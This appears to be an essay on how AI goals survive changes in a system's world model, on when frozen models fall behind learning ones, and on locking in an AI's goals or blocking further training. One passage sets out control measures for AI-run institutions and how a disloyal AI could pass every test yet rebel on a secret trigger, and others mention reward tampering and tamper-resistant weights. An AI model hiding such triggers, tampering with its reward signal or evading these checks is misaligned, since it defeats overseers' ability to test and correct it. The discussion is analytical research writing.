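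De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to translate a utility function automatically. He uses "ontology" for the model in which an agent describes its environment, and says that an agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal has no clear meaning in a new model. His method constructs a map φ that matches each state s of the new model with a probability distribution over the states o of the old one. The new utility of s is then the average

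U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U(o),

where the sum covers all the old states.

To find φ, de Blanc assumes that each model has a finite number of states. A table of probabilities Tˣ gives the effect of each action x, and another table, A, gives what the agent will observe in each state. He also constructs a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. With good maps, either model can do the other's work. The agent can translate a new state into old terms, predict the effect of an action with the old model, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the aim is

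φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and A₀φ ≈ A₁,

along with the same conditions in reverse. De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and looks for the maps with the smallest total.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see only whether it has reached an end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten runs of his program. The last column adds a case he did not consider, in which the agent wanted to stand on the third of the four squares.

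| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was old square 4 | Value if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc grants that someone might conceivably want the agent to stop one square short, since the corridor is longer than in its original model.

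For diamond, the answer can depend on which instruments the machine has, even when those instruments have little to do with why anyone wanted diamonds. Suppose its old model contains only diamonds, worth 1, and other stones, worth 0. The machine tells them apart with a scratch test that diamonds always pass and other stones always fail. It then finds that carbon-14 diamonds pass 80% of the time, because radioactive decay has damaged some of them. If we choose φ only by how well the models match on observations, it should treat a carbon-14 diamond as an old diamond with probability 0.8, which makes the diamond worth 0.8. If the machine used a density gauge instead, every carbon-14 diamond would fail for being too dense and would be worth 0.

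The choice of Kullback–Leibler divergence is also somewhat arbitrary, and de Blanc's program found several maps that no small adjustment could improve. He called the method ad hoc, said that it would take too much computation for large models, and hoped that others would do better. The general problem is still open. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) asks how an agent should update its beliefs when the definition of a state of the world may change. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that revises its beliefs about cause and effect, but it represents utility as a separate variable and suggests that the agent can reasonably be assumed to observe it directly, so a diamond machine with such a variable would not need to work out what counts as diamond.

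### Preserving past judgements

One natural rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, the machine should value Y as it valued X. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* defends this rule as a default. For example, a machine that values diamonds should still value them after learning that carbon atoms are made of smaller parts.

Arbital presents this as a claim about what an agent should do, since logic doesn't require it. A machine could decide that only basic, indivisible carbon ever mattered, conclude that the universe contains none, and become indifferent to everything. It would be as consistent as a machine that valued the particles. Arbital makes an exception for goals that came from a factual mistake. If someone loves warmth and comes to think that it is a fluid called caloric, she can go back to loving warmth when science shows that caloric doesn't exist. She doesn't have to look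 for the nearest real fluid.

A machine's existing values don't settle how it should value distinctions it learns later, even when those values concern everyday things. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* proposes that agents assign values to events they can think about, such as "this box contains a diamond", without needing a complete physical description of the world. The machine could then study particles without first redefining diamond. If it learns to divide an event into two cases, the values of the cases, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the old value. Suppose a diamond in the box is worth 1, and there is a 1% chance that it consists of carbon-14. Valuing both kinds at 1 satisfies this rule, but so does valuing ordinary diamond at 1.01 and carbon-14 diamond at 0.01, because 0.99 × 1.01 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. A later reviewer of the essay agreed that the problem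 is real but found only a hint of a solution, since the essay doesn't specify how the agent should update these values as it learns.

The machine at least has a good chance of recovering its old concept of diamond from its new theory. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a concept in one model must be recoverable from another model that makes the same predictions. Suppose that either of two chips from one stone is enough to reveal whether the stone is diamond, and that the new theory accounts for everything the chips have in common. Whatever the theory uses to explain what they share must then be enough to determine whether the stone is diamond, because both chips couldn't carry that information any other way. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. It applies only to things the old theory predicted correctly, and it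 doesn't settle whether to keep valuing the old category once a finer one is available.

### Pointing to the goal

The engineers could try to avoid describing diamond by defining the goal in terms of the machine's own observations, whose form doesn't change, as AIXI's designer did with its reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want changes in the world, and a signal is only a proxy for them. A machine whose goal was to see pictures of diamonds could take over its own camera and show itself pictures. Even this kind of goal needs some interpretation. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to goals about its whole history of actions and observations, and find that some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history. One can interpret the missing remainder as a chance that the agent dies or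 as complete ignorance of what comes next, and each interpretation suggests a different way to calculate expected utility.

A better target might be whatever causes pictures of diamonds. But the machine would need a model in which it could identify causes, and the arbitrary programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses don't guarantee that. Several things may also fit the description, since the photographer, the camera and the diamond all help cause the picture.

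*Ontology identification* also considers a program that searches each new model for a recognisable structure. It looks for clusters containing six particles of each of three kinds, with every cluster bonded to four others like it. The machine could repeat the search whenever its model of physics changed. But its engineers would have to guess a lot about the future model to write the search, and this one would exclude carbon-14, which has eight neutrons, even if nobody intended that.

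### Staying uncertain between translations

If the machine can't tell which translation is right, it can give each one a probability. Suppose it can make 10 tonnes of ordinary diamond, or spend some of its resources on adding neutrons and end up with a tenth fewer atoms. If a tonne of ordinary diamond counts as 1, the first plan scores 10 by either measure, while the second scores 9 by atoms and 9 × 14/12 = 10.5 by weight. At even odds the second plan averages 9.75, so the machine makes ordinary diamond. It would add neutrons only if it were more than two-thirds sure that weight was the right measure.

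That threshold depends on the unit. If the machine instead set a batch of carbon-14 diamond with the same number of atoms equal to 1, the threshold would rise to 70%. The goal gives no reason to prefer either unit.

*Ontology identification* recommends asking the programmers, especially when the translations call for different strategies. But "programmer" is also a term in the machine's model of the world. If its instructions describe programmers as made of carbon atoms, and its new physics contains only quantum fields, it may be unable to identify the programmers.

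### Keeping the old picture

The machine could avoid translating its goal by keeping its old physics. *Ontology identification* describes a version of AIXI that can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. When experiments reveal nuclei, it can't conclude that atoms have parts. Its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and controlling what its camera shows. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the supposed simulation, and nobody knows what it would do to the diamonds in ours.

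That agent has unlimited computing power, so it can still predict its observations. A real machine couldn't run such an elaborate simulation and would make worse predictions. For example, it might never think of fusing lighter elements into carbon, which a rival that understood nuclei could do to make far more diamond.

In this case, fixing the goal means stopping the machine from learning more about what carbon is. The goal keeps its exact meaning only because no evidence can change the machine's view of carbon. The machine can still learn where to find coal or how to build a better press, but it can't learn anything that would make it reconsider what "carbon" means.

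People manage a looser version of this. *Ontological crisis in humans* argues that we keep our everyday picture of selves, other people and objects, leave our values attached to it, and use physics formulas only where they help. This lets us benefit from physics without deciding which movements of particles count as pain. According to the essay, this approach probably would not work in a future where people could have many copies or merge their minds, and there may be no principled translation of human values.

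### Whether translation changes the goal

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) treats a translation as sound if it connects different symbols to the same objects, as with "red" and the Latin "rubrum". By that standard, a machine that values diamonds and moves from "carbon" to "atoms with six protons" has kept its goal, provided it still values the same stones. If it stopped valuing stones it had correctly counted as diamond, its goal would have changed.

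New distinctions fall between these cases. The old goal didn't specify whether to count kilograms or atoms, so a machine that chooses one makes its goal more definite without abandoning any of it. Two identical machines could each translate the goal faithfully and still become rivals if one chose kilograms and the other chose atoms. The first would add neutrons, which the second would consider a waste. *Ontology identification* compares this with deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of the mental abilities we value in people and lack others. More facts about their brains help with that decision but don't settle it. Totschnig is therefore right that understanding can change what a goal means to an agent, though a translation can also leave every earlier judgement in place.

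After many translations, the choices added in each one could affect how the goal applies to most possible outcomes more than anything the engineers said. A goal can therefore keep its wording and all its original examples without determining much about the future.

### Whether greater intelligence helps

A more intelligent agent should be better at translating its goal into new concepts. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem about agents that get near-optimal results across a wide range of changes to their environment. Such an agent's behaviour determines an approximate causal model of everything in the environment that matters to its utility, and the model is exact if its results are optimal. A very capable diamond machine would therefore have to track what produces diamond, which should make diamond easier to pick out in its model. Wentworth and Lorell also note that people and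 neural networks often seem to arrive at similar concepts. And the evidence for a new theory usually shows how the old terms fit into it. For example, the experiments that revealed nuclei also showed which nuclei belonged to carbon.

But a more intelligent agent will probably have to translate its goal more often. *Ontology identification* expects a machine to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers new physics. Some current systems already revise their categories as they work. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that starts the unfamiliar interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 without knowing what objects they contain or what counts as success, and revises its hypotheses about both. A powerful AI may also change the world that its goal describes. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that "helpfulness" becomes a different concept once AI-generated misinformation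 is common. Similarly, a diamond machine might invent materials that nobody had needed to classify.

Maximising makes the difficult cases more important. Almost all natural diamond consists of ordinary carbon, so a jeweller can ignore the difference between counting kilograms and counting atoms. A machine built to maximise the total will look for whatever scores best under its translation of the goal. If that translation measures diamond by weight, the best option could well be diamond made of carbon with extra neutrons. The better the machine is at finding extreme solutions, the more its results will depend on distinctions its engineers never considered.

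## Whether a system that has stopped learning can stay superior

A diamond-making machine that won't revise its physics will make far less diamond than a rival that understands atomic nuclei. A system that stops learning does not always lose this much. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly has nothing left to learn about the game, and no later program will beat it. How much a system loses by stopping depends largely on how fast the right answers change and whether its rivals keep learning.

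### What information is worth

I. J. Good, who described machines that design better machines, also explained why a rational agent learns. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), he proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, as judged by the agent. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds forerunners of the proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

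Suppose a gamble pays 10 or 0 with equal chance, and a safe option pays 6. An agent that knows only this takes the safe option, because the gamble is worth 5 on average. If it can find out the result first, it gambles when it would win 10 and otherwise takes the 6, so it expects (10 + 6)/2 = 8. The information is therefore worth 8 − 6 = 2, and the agent should buy it at any lower price.

For the general result, let P(e) be the probability of observing e, and U(a | e) the expected utility of action a after that observation. Then

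Σ P(e) maxₐ U(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(e) U(a | e).

On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best action for each observation. On the right, it picks one action to use in every case. The agent can't do worse on average by looking, because it can always ignore what it sees.

The agent can do worse on a particular occasion. A tip that is right 80% of the time raises the value of the choice from 6 to 7, but one time in ten the agent will gamble on a wrong tip and get nothing. A tip that is right only 55% of the time is worthless, because the agent would take the safe option regardless. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to uncertain evidence, such as a label glimpsed in poor light.

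Good's proof assumes that looking doesn't affect what the agent is betting on. A gardener who digs up a seed to see whether it has sprouted may kill it. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion clearly false. According to Wheeler, the standard reply is that learning has a hidden drawback in every apparent exception, which the agent should weigh against the better choice it could make after learning.

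A rational agent will therefore stop investigating a subject once further study would use more resources than the expected gain is worth. Suppose another soil test would change the garden machine's planting plan only one year in a hundred, and would then improve the harvest by 0.2 of the best possible crop. The test is worth 0.002 of that crop on average. If it uses resources worth more than that, the machine may reasonably never test its soil again.

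### Stopping too soon and never stopping

An agent can stop learning for good reasons and still miss something valuable. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with two options. One gives a reward of 0.5 every day. The other gives nothing until some unknown day and 1 every day after that, but there is an even chance that the day never comes. The agent weights each day's reward 0.9 times as much as the previous day's, and the total is scaled so that a reward of 1 every day is worth 1.

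On the first day, the second option has a one-in-four chance of already giving a reward. Trying it once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which beats the 0.5 from never trying. But suppose the agent tries again on day 100 and gets nothing. It is now about 99% sure that the second option will never give a reward. One more attempt is worth at most 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so it never tries again. If the option starts giving a reward on day 200, the agent will get half of what it could for the rest of its existence, even though it made no mistake by its own standards.

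Designers could insist on an agent that never gives up in this way. Let V* be the most that any policy could earn from the agent's present position, and V what the agent's own policy will earn, each on average. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate,

V* − V → 0

as its experience grows. Cohen and colleagues prove that this requirement is dangerous. Suppose the agent has jumped off a wall nine times and gained nothing. In one possible environment, everything so far has looked exactly the same, but the tenth jump brings the maximum reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must jump again, and the same argument applies after the tenth jump. It therefore tries everything it keeps having the chance to try, over and over. If one of those things has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying it each time,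 its chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is below 1%.

Such an agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it has lost every opportunity to destroy itself. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never settle the question.

The theorem assumes that nothing the agent could do in its real environment would keep its reward close to the maximum forever. It also covers only agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. A machine that began with sound beliefs about what happens when it jumps off a wall would not need to keep jumping to find out. But the theorem still shows that exploring more does not make an agent better without limit.

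Cohen and colleagues propose a different agent, called Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor but still updates its beliefs on whatever it observes. The more it expects to learn from a period of exploration, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its actions. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

### What a frozen guess loses

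Stopping costs most when the world changes. Suppose the world is always in one of two states and switches with probability 0.05 at each step. An agent sees the present state, then stops looking and makes the same guess from then on. After n steps, its guess is right with probability

(1 + 0.9ⁿ)/2,

because each step reduces its advantage over a coin toss by a tenth. Another agent observes every state and predicts that the next will be the same.

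| Steps since the first agent looked | Frozen guess is right | Observing agent is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 80% | 95% |
| 10 | 67% | 95% |
| 20 | 56% | 95% |
| 50 | 50% | 95% |

The frozen guess is no less accurate about the moment when the agent made it. It has simply stopped being relevant.

The observing agent also follows a fixed rule, "expect no change", and needs only fresh observations to apply it. If the world began to switch with probability 0.95, that rule would be right only 5% of the time, while an agent that kept estimating the rate of change would soon reverse its predictions and be right 95% of the time. Designers could build such an estimate into the fixed program, just as a Q-learner learns without changing its program. But a program with a few built-in adjustments can handle only the kinds of change its designers foresaw, unless one of those adjustments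 is a general ability to learn.

Abel and colleagues use this contrast to define continual reinforcement learning problems as those in which all of the best agents keep learning forever, relative to a chosen set of base behaviours. They give Go as an example of an ordinary problem, because an agent that has mastered the game can stop learning. Labelling pictures is also an ordinary problem if one fixed rule labels every picture correctly, since an agent can find that rule and stop. It becomes a continual one if the correct labels keep shifting, because every fixed rule eventually fails and the best agents keep switching between rules.

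They also prove that a problem usually stops being of this type if the set of base behaviours includes a best agent. With unlimited memory and computation, designers could in principle write a single rule in advance that covered every situation.

### A world too big to store

Even in a world that never changed, a limited agent might need to keep learning. The "big world hypothesis" of Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton holds that for many problems the world is vastly larger than the agent. In a talk summarised by Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, Javed said the world is several orders of magnitude larger, so the agent cannot represent the best policy. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) likewise motivate continual learning by considering a small agent that cannot store everything there is to know about its world.

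Suppose a garden has 1,000 beds, each with its own best watering schedule, and the machine can remember only 50 schedules. It works in each bed for ten days before moving to the next, and it needs one day to work out a schedule. If it learns 50 schedules and then stops learning, it will be right in 5% of the beds. If it keeps replacing old schedules with new ones, it will be right nine days out of ten, even though the best schedules never change. With enough memory for all 1,000 schedules, it could learn them once and stop.

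Bigger computers may not solve the problem. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning (2025)* reports that Javed and Sutton expect their hypothesis to hold even as computing power grows exponentially, partly because more computing power lets machines sense the world in finer detail. A better camera, for example, gives the garden machine more leaves to track. Rivals can use bigger computers too, which makes their behaviour harder to predict.

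The same work contrasts this with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, which says that large models trained in different ways converge on the same picture of reality. If that is right, an agent trained on enough varied simulations could do well in the real world without further training. Each hypothesis may hold for different subjects. For example, a model could learn the laws of chemistry once, but it couldn't use them to work out where a particular family left its watering can.

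Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, try to make the hypothesis precise for agents of any size. They treat an agent as a small computation running inside a much larger one, so the agent's capacity is always less than its world's. They then define a quantity called interactivity,

I = K(future) − K(future | past),

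where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's behaviour. Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but its past makes that behaviour much easier to predict. For a version that agents can estimate from their own prediction errors, they prove that an agent trying to maximise it does worse if it stops learning, however large it is.

This theorem is less general than it may sound. The estimated version of interactivity measures how much better an agent predicts by continuing to learn than by stopping, so an agent that stops learning scores zero by construction. A machine whose goal is to produce tomatoes has no reason to maximise interactivity unless that leads to more tomatoes. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate, without proving it, that an agent able to sustain high interactivity could also learn to do well at other goals.

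### Learning in one place and working in another

Drexler accepts that a superior AI industry would have to keep learning, but denies that each system it produced would have to. People learn and work with the same brain, one experience at a time. AI developers can gather the experience of many running systems, learn from it centrally, test the result and send out an upgrade. If 1,000 garden machines each tried a different variety of tomato this year, next year's release could include all 1,000 results. A single machine that tried one variety a year would need 1,000 years to learn as much.

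Reinforcement learning already separates learning a skill from using it. Rewards shape an agent's behaviour during training, but the trained agent can use its skills without further rewards. Drexler treats the ability to learn as one more service that software can provide. Some systems would specialise in developing new systems, and even a superintelligent system that designed aircraft could stay the same between releases.

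In the two-state world, an agent that got a new observation every ten steps and kept the same guess in between would be right about 79% of the time. With an observation every three steps, it would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 95% if it observed every step. Frequent releases can therefore make up for most of what frozen systems lose, if the world changes little between releases. They help less with facts that matter to only one user or for only one afternoon, because a central developer won't learn of them in time.

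Drexler's argument is persuasive about individual systems, but it doesn't show that learning could end altogether, because the developers and their tools never stop learning. If they did, every system they had released would begin to go out of date.

### Frozen models that take notes

Much current practice resembles Drexler's description. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan and Taylor, 2026) describes the models behind AI agents as frozen at deployment, so an agent that works out a difficult request today starts from nothing if it gets the same request tomorrow. Developers still revise their models from one version to the next.

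Developers now build systems around the frozen model to carry information from one task to the next. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey these methods in *Continual Learning in Transition* and find that research on continual learning is expanding from a model's weights to the system around it. Systems that once only looked things up in a fixed collection now write to a memory that lasts between sessions. Some agents also write small programs for tasks they have solved and reuse them later, or revise their instructions. The survey distinguishes these lasting changes from extra thinking about a single question, which can improve the answer but usually doesn't change the system.

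Tablan and Taylor tested how much this kind of memory helps. After each task, their system turned the feedback into general rules in ordinary language and stored them for later use. In one version, the feedback was only whether the agent had succeeded, and in another it included corrections. They tested the system with Mistral Large, a model that organisations can run on their own computers, and with the more advanced Claude Sonnet 5. Agents with and without the memory started at about the same level. As the memory filled, the success rate of the agents using it rose, while that of the others stayed flat. Tablan and Taylor work for The Memory Company, so they have an interest in the result, but it does show that a system can improve at its work while its weights stay frozen.

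Notes have limits, because the system has to find the right one at the right moment and some skills are hard to put into words. For example, a person can't learn to ride a bicycle from a list of rules. A frozen model may also understand a new idea in its notes less well than one it learned in training. That would fit the earlier finding that even very capable models struggled to use new patterns that appeared only in their input.

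### Models that keep training

Developers could let a model's weights go on changing during use. The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages what a network learned from earlier ones. If the network has reached task k, and Lᵢ is its average error on task i, the aim is to keep the total

L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₖ

low, even though most of the data for the earlier tasks is no longer available. Researchers have tried mixing in examples from earlier tasks, limiting changes to the weights that mattered most for them, and giving each task its own part of the network.

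Hou and colleagues review evidence that forgetting remains a problem in language models. Luo and colleagues found that models lost knowledge and reasoning ability as training on new instructions continued, and that among models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the larger ones lost more. Tests on a benchmark called TRACE showed that training on a series of new tasks could also weaken a model's safety training. Some of the damage may be only apparent, since Zheng and colleagues found that a model sometimes still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the old task. They also found that freezing the network's lowest layers largely prevents this.

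Some training methods reduce forgetting. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models of up to 10 billion weights on new text with almost no drop in performance on the old material, by raising the learning rate again at the start and mixing in a little of the original text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, also tends to cause less forgetting than training on examples from elsewhere, which can pull the model further from its earlier behaviour.

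A network that keeps training can also become worse at learning. Dohare and colleagues described this "loss of plasticity" in *Nature* in 2024. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few of the network's least-used units so that it always has some fresh ones. The problem appeared again in a 2025 paper by Lewandowski and colleagues, which set networks the task of continually producing behaviour that they could learn to predict but could not predict yet. Deep networks with a standard type of nonlinear unit collapsed. Deep linear networks did not collapse, and they did better when they were deeper or wider, but linear networks can represent far fewer functions. So a system may gradually stop learning even if its designers never freeze it.

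Continual training can already improve results in narrower work. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that predict when machines at Bosch will need maintenance, using data from five years and 25 product configurations. The factories could not keep all of their old sensor readings. Methods designed for continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives. Those alternatives included other ways of updating a model, so the figure measures the benefit of updating it well, not the full loss from freezing it.

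Freezing a model also helps preserve its certification. *In-Cell Learning* argues that the main drawback of learning after release is losing certification, not the computing time required. A released model's benchmark results, safety reviews and sometimes outside approval apply to one exact set of stored numbers. The method in that paper leaves those numbers unchanged, but a running model that has learned new facts may still behave differently from the one people tested. A hospital might reasonably prefer a slightly outdated system with known faults to a current one with unknown faults.

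### Chess, science and competition

In a closed task with fixed rules, a system can stop learning and keep all its skill. A chess program that beats every human player today will probably still do so in fifty years, since the rules won't have changed and people improve slowly. But the program doesn't play perfectly, so another program could overtake it. It also can't adapt to an opponent who studies it. Suppose it loses one game in 10,000 and always plays the same move in the same position. A rival that plays 10,000 practice games against a copy has about a 63% chance of winning at least one. If it wins one, it can repeat the winning moves whenever it plays the same side. Varying the program's moves would make this harder, but the rival could still look for the kinds of position the program misjudges.

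Unlike chess, science is open-ended, because each discovery creates new questions and sometimes new concepts. A frozen system could make discoveries for some time by applying what it knows to untried problems. It could also record its results and reread them later. If the field's new ideas filled 100 pages a year and the system could take in 1,000 pages at once, it would run out of room after ten years. It would then have to work from summaries or look up a few pages at a time. That may be enough while new results fit its existing concepts, but it would be a serious handicap after a change as deep as the discovery of atomic nuclei, when using the new theory well takes practice as well as reading.

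A system that has stopped learning will eventually lose its lead to rivals that keep learning. If it starts out twice as capable as a rival that improves by 10% a year, the rival overtakes it in the eighth year. If the rival improves by 50% a year, it overtakes in the second year. The lead lasts longer where there is little room for improvement. A garden machine that already grows 95% of the best possible crop will never be more than about 5% behind, which a family would hardly notice. In an auction or a war, the same gap could mean losing everything.

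A system that has stopped learning could try to protect its lead by preventing its rivals from learning. It would then have to recognise rivals and ways of learning that did not exist when it stopped.

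## Whether people could fix an AI's goal or stop its learning for good

Rivals would be less of a threat to a system that has stopped learning if its makers controlled every other powerful system. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) consider an extreme case, in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a single institution, staff it with AI and give it the means to defend itself. They argue that the institution could spend millions of years, and perhaps trillions, pursuing almost any goal its founders chose. This would be a form of lock-in, in which some set of values determines the future for a very long time.

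The argument assumes AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, but it doesn't assume superintelligence. It is about what would be feasible, not what is likely. For the institution to have an even chance of keeping its goal for a million years, its risk of losing that goal must average no more than about one in 1.4 million a year.

### How an institution could keep its goal

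A written constitution can't answer questions its writers never considered. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore store the goal in minds, either digital copies of human brains or AI systems that had discussed many borderline cases with the founders. For example, a family could store an AI that knew them well, so their descendants could ask it whether some new fruit counted as a tomato.

Keeping several copies can make digital storage extremely reliable. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of changing by accident before the next check, and the institution restores every copy to the majority value. The majority will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000 with three copies, and about 4 times in 10 billion with eleven. The same method works for calculations, if several computers carry out each step and pass on the most common answer. The accidents must be independent, so the institution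 would also spread the copies across many places to keep a single earthquake from destroying them all.

Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program correctly, but a program that is running correctly may still change its goal as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to prevent this:

- For a difficult decision, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original AI, which has had no chance to drift, and tells it only what it needs to know.
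- It gives several fresh copies the same evidence in different orders. If their answers depend on the order, something other than the goal is affecting the decision.
- It often resets its working AIs to a state it has tested thoroughly.
- Where a job requires long experience, as engineering does, copies with less experience approve each new design.

These checks work best against random drift. A majority vote doesn't help if the same argument misleads every copy. A disloyal AI might also wait for a signal that its testers cannot produce. For example, it could behave perfectly in every test and rebel only when shown the factors of some enormous number. Nobody may be able to work out those factors, but the AI could easily check them by multiplying. Finnveden and colleagues would supervise an AI whenever such an input appeared, and use tools to interpret its internal computations. They think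 such tools could probably be good enough eventually, if the institution chose AI designs partly because they were easy to interpret.

The institution could forbid its AIs to study any subject that kept changing their values. It could halt philosophy or, in the extreme case, all technological and social progress. Its AIs would then have little left to learn, so little would cause their values to drift. But an institution that halted progress too early might never develop the technology to leave Earth, where the ageing sun will end complex life in one or two billion years. It might also have to stop everyone else from learning, since rivals with better AI could threaten it.

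### What the institution would depend on

Empires have usually fallen through invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technology or rebellion. Nazi Germany, which its leaders said would last a thousand years, fell after twelve. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a world institution run by loyal AI would avoid most of these dangers. It would have no foreign enemies, its staff would not age, and its soldiers would not change sides. It could survive a volcanic winter on nuclear power.

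It could also afford to assign an AI to watch every person. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall a lot. They suspect much less surveillance would be needed, perhaps only enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or settling other planets without permission.

All this depends on people first learning how to give an AI the goal they intend. Finnveden and colleagues think the founders would face a relatively easy version of that problem, because their AIs need only human-level ability and, without competitors, could be slow and expensive. They are confident about storage and defence, but less confident that the AIs would be loyal and stay loyal. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. Leaving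 aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

I. J. Good's machines, each designing a better one, would make the institution's job much harder, because its safeguards work best when the testers are at least as capable as the AI they test. The institution might improve its AIs in small steps, with many testers checking each slightly stronger system, but Tětek and colleagues showed that small errors in choosing successors can build up. The case for permanence is therefore strongest for an institution that stops improving its AI at about human level. Even then, the institution keeps the goal, rather than the AI, by constantly resetting and replacing AIs that might lose it.

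### Blocking one subject

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own guarded computers can stop them from changing by not training the model, but it can resume training whenever it likes. If it publishes the weights, anyone can train a copy, and the company cannot recall the copies. A licence or a law could forbid further training, but it would restrain only people who obeyed it or feared getting caught. Some researchers are therefore looking for a way to build a technical barrier to further training into the weights.

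*SOPHON* (2024) set two requirements for such a barrier. Training the model in a forbidden area should take at least as much effort as training a new model from scratch, and the model should stay just as good at its original work. Earlier methods made a model perform badly in the forbidden area, but a little training on examples from that area could undo them.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep language models from learning dangerous biological knowledge in the first place. They removed documents that might contain it, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The stricter of their two filters dropped every document with at least two words or phrases from a list, which removed about 8% of the main training text. The models trained on filtered text did about as well on other subjects as an unfiltered one.

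The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much training as when developers added protection afterwards. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't undo the filtering either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on a chosen subject.

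This is probably because safety training usually hides knowledge instead of removing it, so a little more training can uncover it again. A filtered model has no such knowledge to uncover, but it can still learn the subject. The attack used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training, so someone with far more material and computing power might succeed.

The filtered models also answered questions well when given a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking made them worse at using such passages, so filtering and circuit breaking worked better together than alone. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested worked when an attacker both trained the model and supplied the passage.

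Developers' own tests have often overstated how well such defences work. *TamperBench* (2026) cites a finding that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while in other researchers' tests the best defences resisted only several hundred. The paper offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 models.

### Blocking all further training

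Making a model resist training on any subject is more ambitious. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, do this by hiding which of a model's weights its makers trained. After 500 trial steps, they select the 70% of weights that training is pushing hardest to change. They train only those and leave the rest at their random starting values. They then publish all the weights but keep the selection, called the mask, secret. Anyone who trains the model without the mask changes both groups of weights, which disturbs what the model has already learned.

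They compared a masked model with an ordinary one, each with about 1.1 billion weights, on nine standard language tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of those tests, before and after someone who didn't have the mask trained all the weights for that test.

| Test | Ordinary model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| Is this film review favourable? | 50.7 → 83.1 | 50.8 → 76.0 |
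| Does this passage answer the question? | 50.6 → 79.4 | 50.7 → 63.8 |
| Does one sentence follow from, contradict or leave open another? | 36.8 → 71.2 | 32.8 → 59.5 |

The masked model learned less but still learned a good deal, though it got worse on two of the other tests. Before this training, both models scored close to chance on the three tests in the table, so those starting scores give little evidence about whether the mask had harmed the original model. The theoretical argument considers how a training step affects the model's error on its *original* material. This helps explain why the model forgets, but it doesn't prove that the model can't learn something new.

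Anyone who has the mask can train the model more effectively. Wang and colleagues intend this, so that developers can authorise some users. Their method therefore gives developers some control over who can train the model effectively, but it doesn't end learning for good.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes a way to make all further training as slow as the developer likes without changing the model's answers. Training moves the weights in small steps, and the steepest direction limits how large a step can safely be. If a developer rewrites the network so that one direction becomes extremely steep, every step has to be tiny, and progress in all other directions slows down. One version of the method adds layers that do nothing, then alters them and the neighbouring layers so that the changes cancel out.

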